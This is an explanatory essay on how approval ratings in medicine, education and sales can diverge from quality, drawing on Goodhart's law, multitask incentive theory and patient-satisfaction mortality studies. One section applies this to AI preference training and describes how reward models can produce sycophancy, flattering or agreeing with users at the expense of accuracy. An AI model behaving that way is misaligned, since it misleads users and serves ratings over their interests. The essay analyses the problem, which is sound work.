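# When approval ratings stop tracking quality: evidence from medicine, education and customer service, and what it implies for AI

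## What approval ratings measure and what depends on them

An approval rating is a score people give to show how satisfied they were with a service or how good they thought it was. Hospitals collect ratings from patients, universities from students and companies from customers, and many of them use the results to set pay or decide promotions. Ratings cost little to collect, while the quality managers want to know about, such as whether a diagnosis was correct or whether students still remember a course two years later, is slow and expensive to measure. Ratings therefore serve as a proxy, or stand-in, for that quality. Researchers in medicine, education and business have long studied how good a proxy they are, and how that changes once somebody's income depends on them. Their findings now interest people who study artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems partly on human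 ratings.

A patient with a cold books a video appointment and wants an antibiotic. The doctor knows it won't help. According to *Manage Common Cold*, an advice page from the CDC, the US public health agency, antibiotics do not work against viruses and will not make the patient feel better. The doctor can write the prescription anyway or spend a few minutes explaining why not. As soon as the call ends, the patient is asked on screen to rate the doctor from one to five stars.

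*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian et al., 2024) analysed 47,695 rated video visits at Included Health, a US company, by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection. It excluded patients with another diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic. Patients gave five stars in 97.7% of visits where they received an antibiotic and 92.4% of visits where they received no prescription.

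That gap looks small, and Kambam and colleagues themselves question whether it is meaningful, but it is proportionally larger among low ratings. Patients without a prescription gave fewer than five stars in 7.6% of visits, compared with 2.3% for patients with an antibiotic, and they gave a single star in about 1 visit in 41, compared with 1 in 700. When 95% of all ratings are perfect, a doctor's average depends almost entirely on the few unhappy patients. Doctors seem to know this. In surveys that Kambam and colleagues cite, they named fear of a poor rating as one reason for overprescribing. Still, the company had trained its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic would not help, and they prescribed one in only 14.8% of these visits while keeping very high ratings. This suggests that doctors can refuse to prescribe an antibiotic and keep a good score, although each refusal carries a small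 risk of a poor rating.

### The main instruments

The star rating in an app is the simplest way to measure approval. American hospitals use a much more careful method, HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps"), the US government's standard patient-experience survey for hospital inpatients. A patient-experience survey covers what happened in a patient's care, such as how often doctors listened. HCAHPS belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

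CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024) describes how the survey is run. Every month the hospital, or a survey firm working for it, draws a random sample of adults who spent at least one night there. It contacts them by post, phone or web between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave, and staff may not hand out the survey while patients are still in hospital. The survey has 32 questions, 22 of them about the stay itself, and takes about eight minutes. Patients answer many of those 22 with "never", "sometimes", "usually" or "always". Two questions ask for an overall verdict. Patients rate the hospital from 0 (the worst hospital possible) to 10 (the best), and say whether they would recommend it to friends and family (NRC Health, *Updated HCAHPS Survey Dimensions*, 2024).

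CMS adjusts the results for differences between hospitals' patients and publishes them online. The sample leaves out patients who died in the hospital or went on to a hospice or nursing home, so some of the people for whom care went worst never give a rating, and adjusting the answers cannot fully correct for this. According to CMS's *HCAHPS*, the results have counted since October 2012 in Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, the Medicare programme that bases part of hospitals' payment on quality scores.

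HCAHPS belongs to a family of surveys that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, has overseen since 1995, according to AHRQ's *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys*. The family also covers care outside hospitals. It includes the Clinician & Group survey, in which patients answer questions about their visits to a doctor's practice over the previous months. CMS administers some of these surveys for public reporting or payment, according to AHRQ's *CAHPS Patient Experience Surveys and Guidance*.

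Universities rely on the student evaluation of teaching, a questionnaire in which students rate a course and its teacher, often on a scale of one to five. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), describes the usual practice. Students fill in the form in the last few weeks of classes, before they receive their final grades. They rate the teacher's overall effectiveness and qualities such as knowledge, clarity, organisation, friendliness and fairness. The university averages the answers and treats the average as a measure of how well the person teaches. Administrators then use it in decisions on hiring, firing, merit pay, promotion and tenure (a permanent post), so a few points can matter a great deal to a lecturer on a temporary contract.

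In the car trade the equivalent is the Customer Satisfaction Index, a carmaker's survey score for a dealership. (JD Power's Customer Service Index has the same initials but is a separate measure, on a 1,000-point scale (JD Power, 2026).) New-car buyers receive the survey soon after the purchase and typically answer on a ten-point scale. Jones, who worked in dealerships for 12 years, explains in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* that targets of 95% or higher are common, so an 8 or a 9 out of 10 helps the salesperson about as little as a zero. A salesperson with six surveys at 95% and one at 90% averages 94.3% and misses a 95% target for the month. Salespeople plead with buyers for tens because the bonus can exceed a third of their total earnings.

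The dealership's income and ability to expand also partly depend on the score. Sonic Automotive, one of the largest car retailers in the United States, says in its annual report for 2025, which appears on Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, that several carmakers pay a dealership extra per vehicle if its score reaches a certain level. All of them consider the score when deciding whether a retailer may acquire another dealership. Sonic also uses the score to help set incentive pay for its executives and some staff.

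The most widespread business rating is the Net Promoter Score, which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003. It is based on a single question. In the typical form given in Bain & Company's *The Ultimate Question 2*, customers are asked how likely they are, on a scale from zero to ten, to recommend the company to a friend or colleague. Companies ask this after, for example, an online purchase or a call to a helpline. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are counted as promoters, 7 or 8 as passives, and 0 to 6 as detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors.

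Suppose 100 customers answer, of whom 50 are promoters, 30 are passives and 20 are detractors. The score is 50 − 20 = 30. If ten of the passives answer 9 instead of 8, the average answer rises by a tenth of a point, but the score jumps to 40. If ten of the detractors answer 6 instead of 0, the average rises by 0.6, but the score stays at 30. An employee who wants to raise the score should therefore work on customers who are just short of being promoters, and can neglect the angriest ones without lowering it.

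Two-thirds of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, use the Net Promoter system, according to Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0*. Some firms report their scores to investors, and some have tied them to frontline staff's bonuses. The article defends the method but calls such bonuses an abuse, because they made employees care more about the score than about learning to serve customers better.

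### Satisfaction and reported experience

AHRQ's *What Is Patient Experience?* distinguishes patient satisfaction from patient experience, though people often use the word "satisfaction" for both. Satisfaction is about whether care met the patient's expectations, and a survey might measure it by asking "How happy were you with the doctor?" Experience is about whether something happened, or how often, as in "How often did the doctor explain things in a way you could understand?"

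Two patients with colds might have identical appointments, in which the doctor explains everything clearly and prescribes no antibiotic. Both can truthfully report that the explanation was clear, but the patient who came for reassurance gives five stars and the one who came for a prescription gives two. Their satisfaction differs because they wanted different things from the same experience. App ratings, the Customer Satisfaction Index and the Net Promoter Score all measure satisfaction. HCAHPS consists mostly of experience questions, plus the two overall verdicts, and student evaluations mix experience and satisfaction questions.

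Questions about frequency can also leave more room to tell good providers from bad ones. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) contains the answers of 2,240 hospital patients to a trial question on how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had. Of these patients, 58.7% chose "always", 25.3% "usually", 12.8% "sometimes" and 3.3% "never". CMS speaks of a strong ceiling effect when at least 90% of answers fall in the top category. The video doctors' star ratings, at 95%, would meet that definition easily. (A hospital stay and a nine-minute video call differ in many other ways, so the form of the question is probably only part of the reason.)

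Fry's *What Is Patient Experience and How Does CAHPS Measure It?* labels experience questions "objective" and satisfaction questions "subjective". Answers to experience questions depend less on expectations, but they are still judgements. For example, whether an explanation was one "you could understand" depends on the patient as well as on the doctor. In the CMS trial, patients in worse health and patients with more education tended to give less favourable answers, and people who answered by telephone gave more favourable ones. CMS corrects for such patterns before it publishes hospital scores, which would be unnecessary if patients simply reported facts.

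### What the person served can and cannot judge

In *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015), a survey researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that patients are the best source of information on communication, courtesy and access to care, and that their reports complement technical measures of quality. Hays rejects some critics' claim that patients lack the expertise to evaluate care at all. This seems right, because only the patient knows whether an explanation made sense, and patients know how long they waited. These aspects of care affect more than comfort. A patient who misunderstands discharge instructions, for example, may take the wrong dose at home.

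Patients also sometimes catch clinical errors. AHRQ quotes a parent whose son left hospital with a drug he was allergic to, even though the allergy was already in his medical record. AHRQ also cites studies linking better patient experience with lower infection rates and fewer deaths among hospitalized heart attack patients. These are correlations, and AHRQ acknowledges that many other factors influence such outcomes, but they are evidence that ratings are not just noise.

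Patients find it much harder to judge whether the doctor chose the right treatment. A cold gets better on its own, but a patient who recovers after taking an antibiotic can easily credit the drug. The harm an antibiotic can do, such as side effects or resistant bacteria, shows up later and partly in other people. If the request for a rating arrives straight after the visit, the patient has not yet had time to recover.

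Similarly, students can tell whether a lecturer was clear, well organised and punctual, but in the last weeks of term they cannot know how much they will retain. That only becomes visible later, for example in a course that builds on the first. A car buyer can judge the salesperson's manners on the day but will learn only over the years whether the extended warranty was worth buying. In some of these cases the rater lacks expertise, and in others the result has not arrived yet. Asking later would help with the second problem but do little for the first.

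### Goodhart's law and three separate claims

The limits on what patients, students and customers can judge would weaken a rating even if nobody tried to influence it. When people do try, Goodhart's law becomes relevant. It says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had held for years tended to break down when the authorities based policy on them. This happens because there are usually several ways to raise a number, and only some of them improve what it measures. People have little reason to use the others until something depends on the number.

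Arguments about approval ratings tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that ratings are a weak measure of quality. If this is true of doctors, patients can learn little from a doctor's star average about how well that doctor diagnoses, and choosing the highest-rated doctor is not much better than choosing at random.

A stronger claim is that people give higher ratings to worse work. The video visits fit this claim for only one decision, whether to prescribe an antibiotic for an illness it cannot treat. They do not establish that highly rated doctors are worse overall. The same doctors might listen better or spot pneumonia sooner, which Kambam and colleagues did not measure.

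The claim closest to Goodhart's law is that rewarding high ratings makes matters worse, which can happen in two ways. The score may rise while the service stays the same, as when a car salesperson begs customers for a ten, leaving the carmaker with less accurate information. Or the service may get worse, as when a doctor protects a rating by writing a prescription they would otherwise have refused.

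None of these claims implies the others. A hospital could reward a weak measure and do no harm if its staff respond by being more courteous and treat illnesses exactly as before. A rating could be a decent guide to quality for years and become a poor one only when a bonus is tied to it. Researchers can compare ratings with results at a single point in time to find out whether a rating is weak or whether higher ratings go with worse results. But to find out whether rewards cause damage, they have to compare providers with and without the reward, or the same providers before and after it. The study of video visits includes neither of these comparisons, so it cannot show whether doctors prescribed more antibiotics because of the ratings.

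### Ratings in the training of AI systems

AI developers use human ratings to train their models. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, which does not by itself make it useful to talk to. Developers then apply preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate higher or choose more often. In the usual procedure, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They cannot judge all the answers that training requires, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts human ratings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and developers commonly fit the scores so that the predicted probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A leads by one point. The language model then generates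 answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is therefore a proxy for human choices, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of an answer. Someone comparing two answers about a rash or a tax rule is in much the same position as the patient with the cold, and can judge which answer is clearer and friendlier but often not which is correct. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training on their choices can produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

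## How rewarding approval could lower quality: the theory

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard economic account of how paying for a measured result can backfire. In most earlier models of incentive pay, the worker had a single task, so a bonus could only make them do more of it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task can still make people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the other tasks.

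One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both effects can occur together, and the model is a way to work out which is larger.

Their most striking result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects these entirely. The builder is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how to divide them, so at a fixed price they will follow the owner's wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, every hour spent on detail costs the builder money, and all the attention goes to speed.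 The best contract therefore contains no bonus at all. (Here courtesy is the part nobody measures. With approval ratings it is usually the reverse, since patients notice courtesy and can miss technical mistakes.)

This is an extreme case, because the builder has no preference of their own for doing the job well. A more general version of the model gives a condition for when a reward is worth offering:

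B₁ > k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and k is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the tasks compete for the same hours, k is 1, and the reward makes sense only if B₁ is greater than B₂. If doing one task makes the other easier, k is negative, and a reward for one improves both. Listening carefully to a patient may be an example, since the patient appreciates it and the doctor learns more about the symptoms.

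Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A hospital could, for example, tie the pay of its catering managers to patients' ratings and leave its surgeons on a salary.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor divides their effort between clinical work x (such as examining the patient and thinking through the diagnosis) and pleasing the patient y (such as chatting or agreeing to requests). The true value of the care is V = 2√x + √y, and the patient's rating is R = √x + 2√y. Both kinds of effort raise both V and R, but clinical work has twice the weight of pleasing the patient in V and half the weight in R. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so quadrupling either kind of effort only doubles its contribution.

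A conscientious doctor on a fixed salary puts in 8 units of effort and splits them 4:1 in favour of clinical work, which is the best split for V whatever the total. When the hospital starts paying for R, the doctor puts in 10 units but splits them 1:4, which is the best split for R. The rating rises by 40% and the care gets 11% worse.

A less diligent colleague gave only 4 units of effort on a salary, also split 4:1. If the same change in pay raises this doctor's effort to the same 10 units, care improves by about a quarter, even though most of the added effort goes into pleasing people.

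| Doctor | Clinical effort (x) | Pleasing effort (y) | True value (V) | Rating (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent, on salary | 6.4 | 1.6 | 6.32 | 5.06 |
| Less diligent, on salary | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.47 | 3.58 |
| Either one, paid for ratings | 2 | 8 | 5.66 | 7.07 |

In theory, then, rewarding approval lowers quality only when the loss from misdirected effort exceeds the gain from added effort. In this example, moving from a 4:1 to a 1:4 split reduces value by 20% for any given total effort, and total effort has to rise by more than 56% to make up for it. The diligent doctor would have to reach 12.5 units.

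The size of the shift also matters. A doctor who cares equally about the rating and the true value of care would split their effort evenly. With 10 units, V and R would both be 6.71, higher than the diligent doctor achieved on a salary. A reward can therefore help if people weigh it against their professional standards, even where it would do damage if it overrode them.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the prediction depends on how much people do without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that older models could ignore this, but that it can decide the result when people have several tasks. Because conscientious staff already work hard, a bonus for ratings has the least effort to gain from them and may divert the most good work. This suggests that rewarding ratings is riskiest where people were already doing the job well.

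### Credence goods

The example assumes that patients undervalue clinical work. Economists' general explanation for why buyers of expert services might do this goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can judge some goods before purchase, such as clothes, and others by using them, such as wine. Darby and Karni added a category they called credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after normal use without paying for further information. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix was diseased, and the patient cannot tell from the result whether it was.

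Buyers can usually judge part of the service they receive. In Chiu and Karni's *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), customers can tell afterwards whether the service solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. A driver knows the mechanic failed if the car still won't start, but if it runs well after the mechanic replaced three parts, the driver can't tell whether replacing one would have been enough. Ratings should therefore do more to discourage too little work than too much.

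Overtreatment doesn't need ratings to occur, because the expert who makes the diagnosis often also sells the cure. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. (Doctors may also differ from other people in health or in their attitude to surgery, so this isn't conclusive.)

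The evidence on whether ratings help in such markets is less clear than the theory might suggest. In *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021) ran an online experiment in which buyers did not know whether they needed a basic or an expensive service. An expert tested each buyer, advised them, and earned more if they bought the expensive one. In some versions, buyers then rated the expert as "satisfied", "neutral" or "unsatisfied", and later buyers saw the ratings. When the test was always right and the service always worked, experts gave less dishonest advice if buyers could rate them.

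That benefit disappeared when the experimenters made the test right only three-quarters of the time, or made the service work only two-thirds of the time. With the unreliable test, even buyers who had bought the expensive service without needing it most often chose the rating "satisfied". With the unreliable service, buyers tended to give experts lower ratings when the expensive service failed through bad luck. The experiment lasted only three rounds, so experts had little time to build a reputation.

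Other laboratory work is more favourable to ratings. *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2025) found that public ratings significantly improved market outcomes. An earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, with 936 participants, found little benefit from reputation and much more from making sellers liable for inadequate treatment. But buyers in that experiment could only recognise sellers they had dealt with before and could not see other people's experiences.

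Feedback can also create a motive to overtreat. In the model in Ayouni and Lanzi's *Credence Goods, Consumer Feedback and (in)Efficiency*, consumers report which treatment they received and whether it worked, and future customers use these reports to decide whether to visit the expert. When the expert's diagnosis fails, the expert gives the major treatment even though a major problem is unlikely, probably because a minor treatment that didn't work would expose the failed diagnosis. Without feedback, the expert doesn't overtreat in this way. An unsure doctor who worries about reviews may have a similar reason to order an extra scan.

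### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Effort moving from one task to another is only one way a rating can stop tracking quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and these can occur together.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without any change in behaviour. A rating is partly quality and partly luck, so choosing the people with the highest ratings also favours the lucky. Suppose a chain of shops promotes its best-rated sales assistants, and luck accounts for half of the variation in ratings. An assistant who scores two points above average will typically be one point better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided with an imperfect measure.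 Both are right, because discounting the scores corrects the chain's expectations but doesn't help it find better assistants. Promoting the top-rated assistants still does some good, but less than their scores suggest.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. A lecturer who shortens an overloaded reading list may improve both ratings and learning. If the lecturer keeps cutting until students have almost nothing to read, ratings may go on rising after learning has started to fall. Data from ordinary courses would not show this, because none of them cut the reading that far.

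Causal Goodhart occurs when managers act on something that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Well-funded hospitals might have both pleasant rooms and enough nurses, so that high ratings and good care go together. A manager who redecorates the wards will probably get better ratings, but patients will wait just as long for a nurse.

Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. For example, a car salesperson who begs for a ten wants the bonus, while the carmaker wants to know how the sale went. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in this category. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The diligent doctor in the worked example also belongs here, though that doctor may be honest and believe that happy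 patients are well-treated patients.

Choosing high scorers can do harm even if nobody changes their behavior in response, and how much harm depends on the errors in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure higher becomes useless, from a strong version, in which it becomes harmful. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an independent error. If both follow a bell curve, the link between score and quality among the top scorers fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than very large differences in true quality, the link can turn negative, so that the highest scorers tend to be worse than those just below them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more narrowly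 than the top 14% could then be counterproductive, even if the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.99.

Errors that large seem unlikely in most approval ratings. A five-star scale can't overstate a doctor's quality by much unless the doctor is dangerously bad. How staff and managers react to the ratings is probably the more serious problem.

### What each research design can show

Managers often choose a performance measure because it correlates with what they want, according to *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2015). This is risky, as the worked example shows. Suppose a researcher studies many doctors on fixed salaries, who all split their effort 4:1 but differ in how hard they work. Each doctor's rating is 80% of the true value of their care, so the correlation is perfect. The researcher would be right to conclude that the highest-rated doctor is the best.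 But if the hospital started paying for ratings, the diligent doctors' care would get worse.

If only some of the diligent doctors respond to the pay, the correlation between ratings and quality can reverse. Those who respond receive a rating of 7.07 and provide care of quality 5.66, while the other diligent doctors receive a rating of 5.06 and provide care of quality 6.32.

Ratings and results can be correlated for reasons other than quality, even where nobody rewards the ratings. A doctor who treats sicker patients may get lower ratings and worse results through no fault of their own. If a university assigns students to teachers at random, later differences in results are due to the teachers or to luck. Such a study can show whether better-rated teachers produce better results under their current incentives, but not what those teachers would do under different ones.

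In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can keep the content of a lecture the same, change only the delivery, and see whether ratings and learning move together. This can show that there is a way to raise ratings without improving learning, but not whether working lecturers would use it to win a bonus.

Comparing people before and after a reward begins helps show what the reward changed, but it also picks up anything else that changed at the time. Many researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people exposed to the reward with the change among people who were not. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the reward. Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, used it to test whether doctors began to "teach to the test" once patients had rated them on Yelp.

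These studies also need a measure of quality other than the rating. In the worked example, both doctors' ratings rise when the hospital starts paying for higher ratings, but one doctor's care improves while the other's gets worse. The hospital could not detect this from the ratings alone.

In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing how closely a measure is associated with the organisation's true goal before and after the measure is introduced. They found evidence consistent with distortion in data from a public-sector organisation. Their test addresses Goodhart's law directly, but a weaker association doesn't necessarily mean worse service. In the worked example, an extra rating point goes with 1.25 points of true value among salaried doctors and only 0.8 among doctors paid for ratings. That decline is the same whether the doctors started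 out diligent and their care got worse, or started out less diligent and their care improved.

Accounts of how people game ratings, such as a salesperson's description of how dealerships get perfect scores, can reveal tactics that statistics would miss. They are good evidence that a tactic exists and of how it works, but they seldom show how common it is or whether customers end up worse off.

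## Patient satisfaction, cost and death: the correlational studies

The best-known evidence that higher ratings might indicate worse care is a study in which the most satisfied patients died at the highest rate. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed the answers of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor at least once in the previous year. The data came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, in which interviewers question a nationally representative sample of Americans several times over two years about their health and medical care.

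Midway through the first year, participants answered five questions about all the doctors and other health workers they had seen in the past 12 months. Four asked how often these workers listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect for what the patient said and spent enough time with the patient. In the fifth, participants rated all this care from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues averaged the five answers with equal weight and used the average to divide patients into four roughly equal groups. They called this measure "patient satisfaction", although four of the five questions are about experience in AHRQ's sense.

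They then compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter. They measured hospital use and spending in the second year, and used national records to track deaths up to the end of 2006. Those records covered 36,428 of the participants for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. They adjusted for factors including age, sex, race, income, education, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and the amount of care people used in the first year.

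| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any hospital admission | Odds ratio 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Any emergency department visit | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Death | Hazard ratio 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |

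The most satisfied patients died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied, a hazard ratio of 1.26. The two groups in between had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither clearly different from 1. The risk therefore didn't climb steadily with satisfaction, as it might have if satisfying patients were harmful in itself. When Fenton and colleagues excluded patients who rated their health as poor and those with three or more chronic diseases, the ratio for the most satisfied group rose to 1.44.

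The spending result depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, average annual spending was $4,729 for the most satisfied patients and $4,646 for the least satisfied, a difference of less than 2%. Spending was highest in the second least satisfied group.

### Discretionary care as an explanation

Fenton and colleagues suggest that the extra deaths may be explained by discretionary care, meaning tests, drugs and procedures that patients often request but that do them little or no medical good. In their account, doctors who agree to the requests have happier patients, some of whom then suffer side effects or complications. Earlier research offers some support for parts of this explanation. Fenton and colleagues cite a finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain.

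They did not observe any of this in their own study. They knew how much care patients received, but not whether patients had asked for it, needed it or been harmed by it. They also didn't compare doctors whose pay depended on ratings with doctors whose pay didn't. They asked for "cautious interpretation" and acknowledged that satisfaction could instead be a marker for illness.

*I can or can not get no satisfaction* (2012), an online discussion of the study, quotes at length from an accompanying commentary by Sirovich, a physician. Sirovich described how overtreatment could please patients even if everyone acted in good faith. Almost any unnecessary scan has a good chance of finding something abnormal. Treating the abnormality usually ends well, because the patient was never in much danger, and both doctor and patient conclude that the scan was a good idea. Sirovich's example is the most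 common type of thyroid cancer. Diagnoses had tripled over 30 years, and many of the additional tumours were very small and apparently harmless. A patient who has one removed will probably believe that a vigilant doctor saved their life because, as with other credence goods, the patient can't tell whether the treatment was needed.

### The objections

Sirovich was also concerned about the size of the effect on deaths, because a 26% excess is much larger than the 12% excess in hospital admissions that might help to cause it. About 1% of the participants died each year, so a 26% excess is roughly two to three extra deaths per 1,000 people. The most satisfied group had about 10 extra people per 1,000 admitted to hospital. If the extra admissions caused all the extra deaths, they would have had to kill nearly one in four of those patients. That is very hard to believe, even if unnecessary drugs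 account for some of the deaths. At the bottom of the confidence interval, a 5% excess, the figure would be about one in twenty, which is less implausible but still high. Hays similarly objects that the estimate would make a good experience of care more dangerous than a major chronic disease.

If overtreatment didn't cause the deaths, the most obvious alternative explanation is that the most satisfied patients were sicker. Sicker patients may need more information, get more of their doctors' time and be more grateful for it, and they are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues replied that their most satisfied patients were in better health than the others, with 28% calling their health excellent compared with 16% of the least satisfied. But after adjustment for other characteristics, people in poor health were more likely than people in excellent health to be in the most satisfied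 group. Fenton and colleagues' list of eight chronic diseases also left out cancer, so two people could look equally healthy in the data even if one had a tumour.

The timing is also a problem. Patients answered the questions once, and some died up to six years later. According to Hays, more than half of the deaths occurred over two years after the answers, and more than half of the people in the most satisfied group reported worse experiences only a year later. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in a letter to the journal titled *Satisfied to Death: A Spurious Result?*, also proposed several methodological reasons why patients with better scores might have more admissions, higher spending and more deaths.

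### The reanalysis and the larger repeat

In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), including Hays, reanalyzed the same survey data with the same statistical method. Their main change was to separate deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it couldn't, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer. They classified only 21% of the 1,287 deaths as preventable.

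For deaths that care could not have prevented, the hazard ratio in the most satisfied group was again 1.26, and it was statistically significant. For preventable deaths it was 1.23 and not significant, probably because there were only about 270 of them. The two estimates are almost identical, so the difference in significance doesn't mean that satisfaction was linked to only one kind of death. The association was just as strong where good care could have made no difference, which suggests that it has more to do with who the satisfied patients were than with how their doctors treated them. This isn't conclusive, because unnecessary care may still have hastened a death that good care couldn't have prevented. If a cancer patient dies after a pointless operation, for example, the death certificate may list only the cancer.

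Xu and colleagues also compared patients who stayed in the same satisfaction group for both years. Those who were very satisfied both times had a hazard ratio of only 1.09 compared with those who were least satisfied both times, and the difference was not significant. The ratio should have been particularly high if satisfying care were dangerous. When the five questions were analyzed separately, only the one about spending enough time with the patient had a significant association with death (1.17). The overall rating from 0 to 10, the closest of the five to an approval rating, had a ratio of 1.10 that could easily have been chance. Doctors tend to spend longer with seriously ill patients, so the result for time fits the illness explanation quite well.

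The reanalysis still found a link between overall satisfaction and deaths from all causes. Fenton's team has cited the reanalysis as a replication, while Hays uses it to argue that the original interpretation was wrong. Both uses are reasonable, because the reanalysis confirmed the correlation but weakened the case that overtreatment explained it.

Several members of the original team then repeated the work with a larger sample. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) analysed 92,952 adults who took part in the survey between 2000 and 2015. They counted only the 907 deaths that occurred within the two years of participation, which largely answers the objection about timing. However, the study uses the same survey and includes the original years, so it isn't an independent replication.

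They ran the analysis three times, adding more adjustments each time. With adjustments only for characteristics such as age, sex, income and education, satisfaction had no association with death, and the odds ratio for the most satisfied group was 0.91. Adding patients' reports of their own health raised the ratio to 1.57, and adding smoking, chronic diseases and use of care raised it only slightly further, to 1.59. Taking account of cancer diagnoses in a separate check made no substantial difference.

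Jerant and colleagues argue that these results count against the idea that the most satisfied patients were simply sicker. If they were, adjusting for health should have weakened the association, but the association appeared only after the adjustment. This is a good argument if people report their health accurately, but people who rate their doctors generously may also rate their own health generously. If two people both call their health "good", and one praises everything while the other complains about everything, the one who praises everything is probably in worse health. Among people who report the same health, the satisfied ones may therefore be sicker, and more of them will die whatever their doctors do. Jerant and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it would produce the pattern they found, even for deaths that medicine can't prevent.

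It doesn't explain why the association appeared only in women. Overtreatment doesn't obviously explain that either, although Jerant and colleagues speculate that women may be more exposed to it because they use more care. They had not predicted a difference between men and women and found it after testing several characteristics, so it may be due to chance. They conclude that something about highly satisfied women may be associated with a higher risk of death. They nevertheless recommend reducing financial incentives for satisfaction, partly because doctors sometimes have to refuse a request or raise an unwelcome subject such as opioid addiction. That may be good advice, but their data on deaths do little to support it.

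The association between higher satisfaction and higher spending appears again in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which covers 10,157 adults in the 2010–2011 round of the same survey. The paper also links higher satisfaction to better self-reported health.

### Studies that found better results with better ratings

Fenton's result is unusual. RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) refers to dozens of studies that found either a positive association between patients' ratings and clinical quality or none. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covers 55 studies from hospitals and primary care, in which positive associations were more common than no association. Patients who reported better experiences tended to be healthier, to use screening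 more and to take their medication as recommended. The evidence on technical quality and on harm to patients was more limited. Some of the studies measured health by asking patients about it, so patients who answer generously could also have made good experiences and good health appear related.

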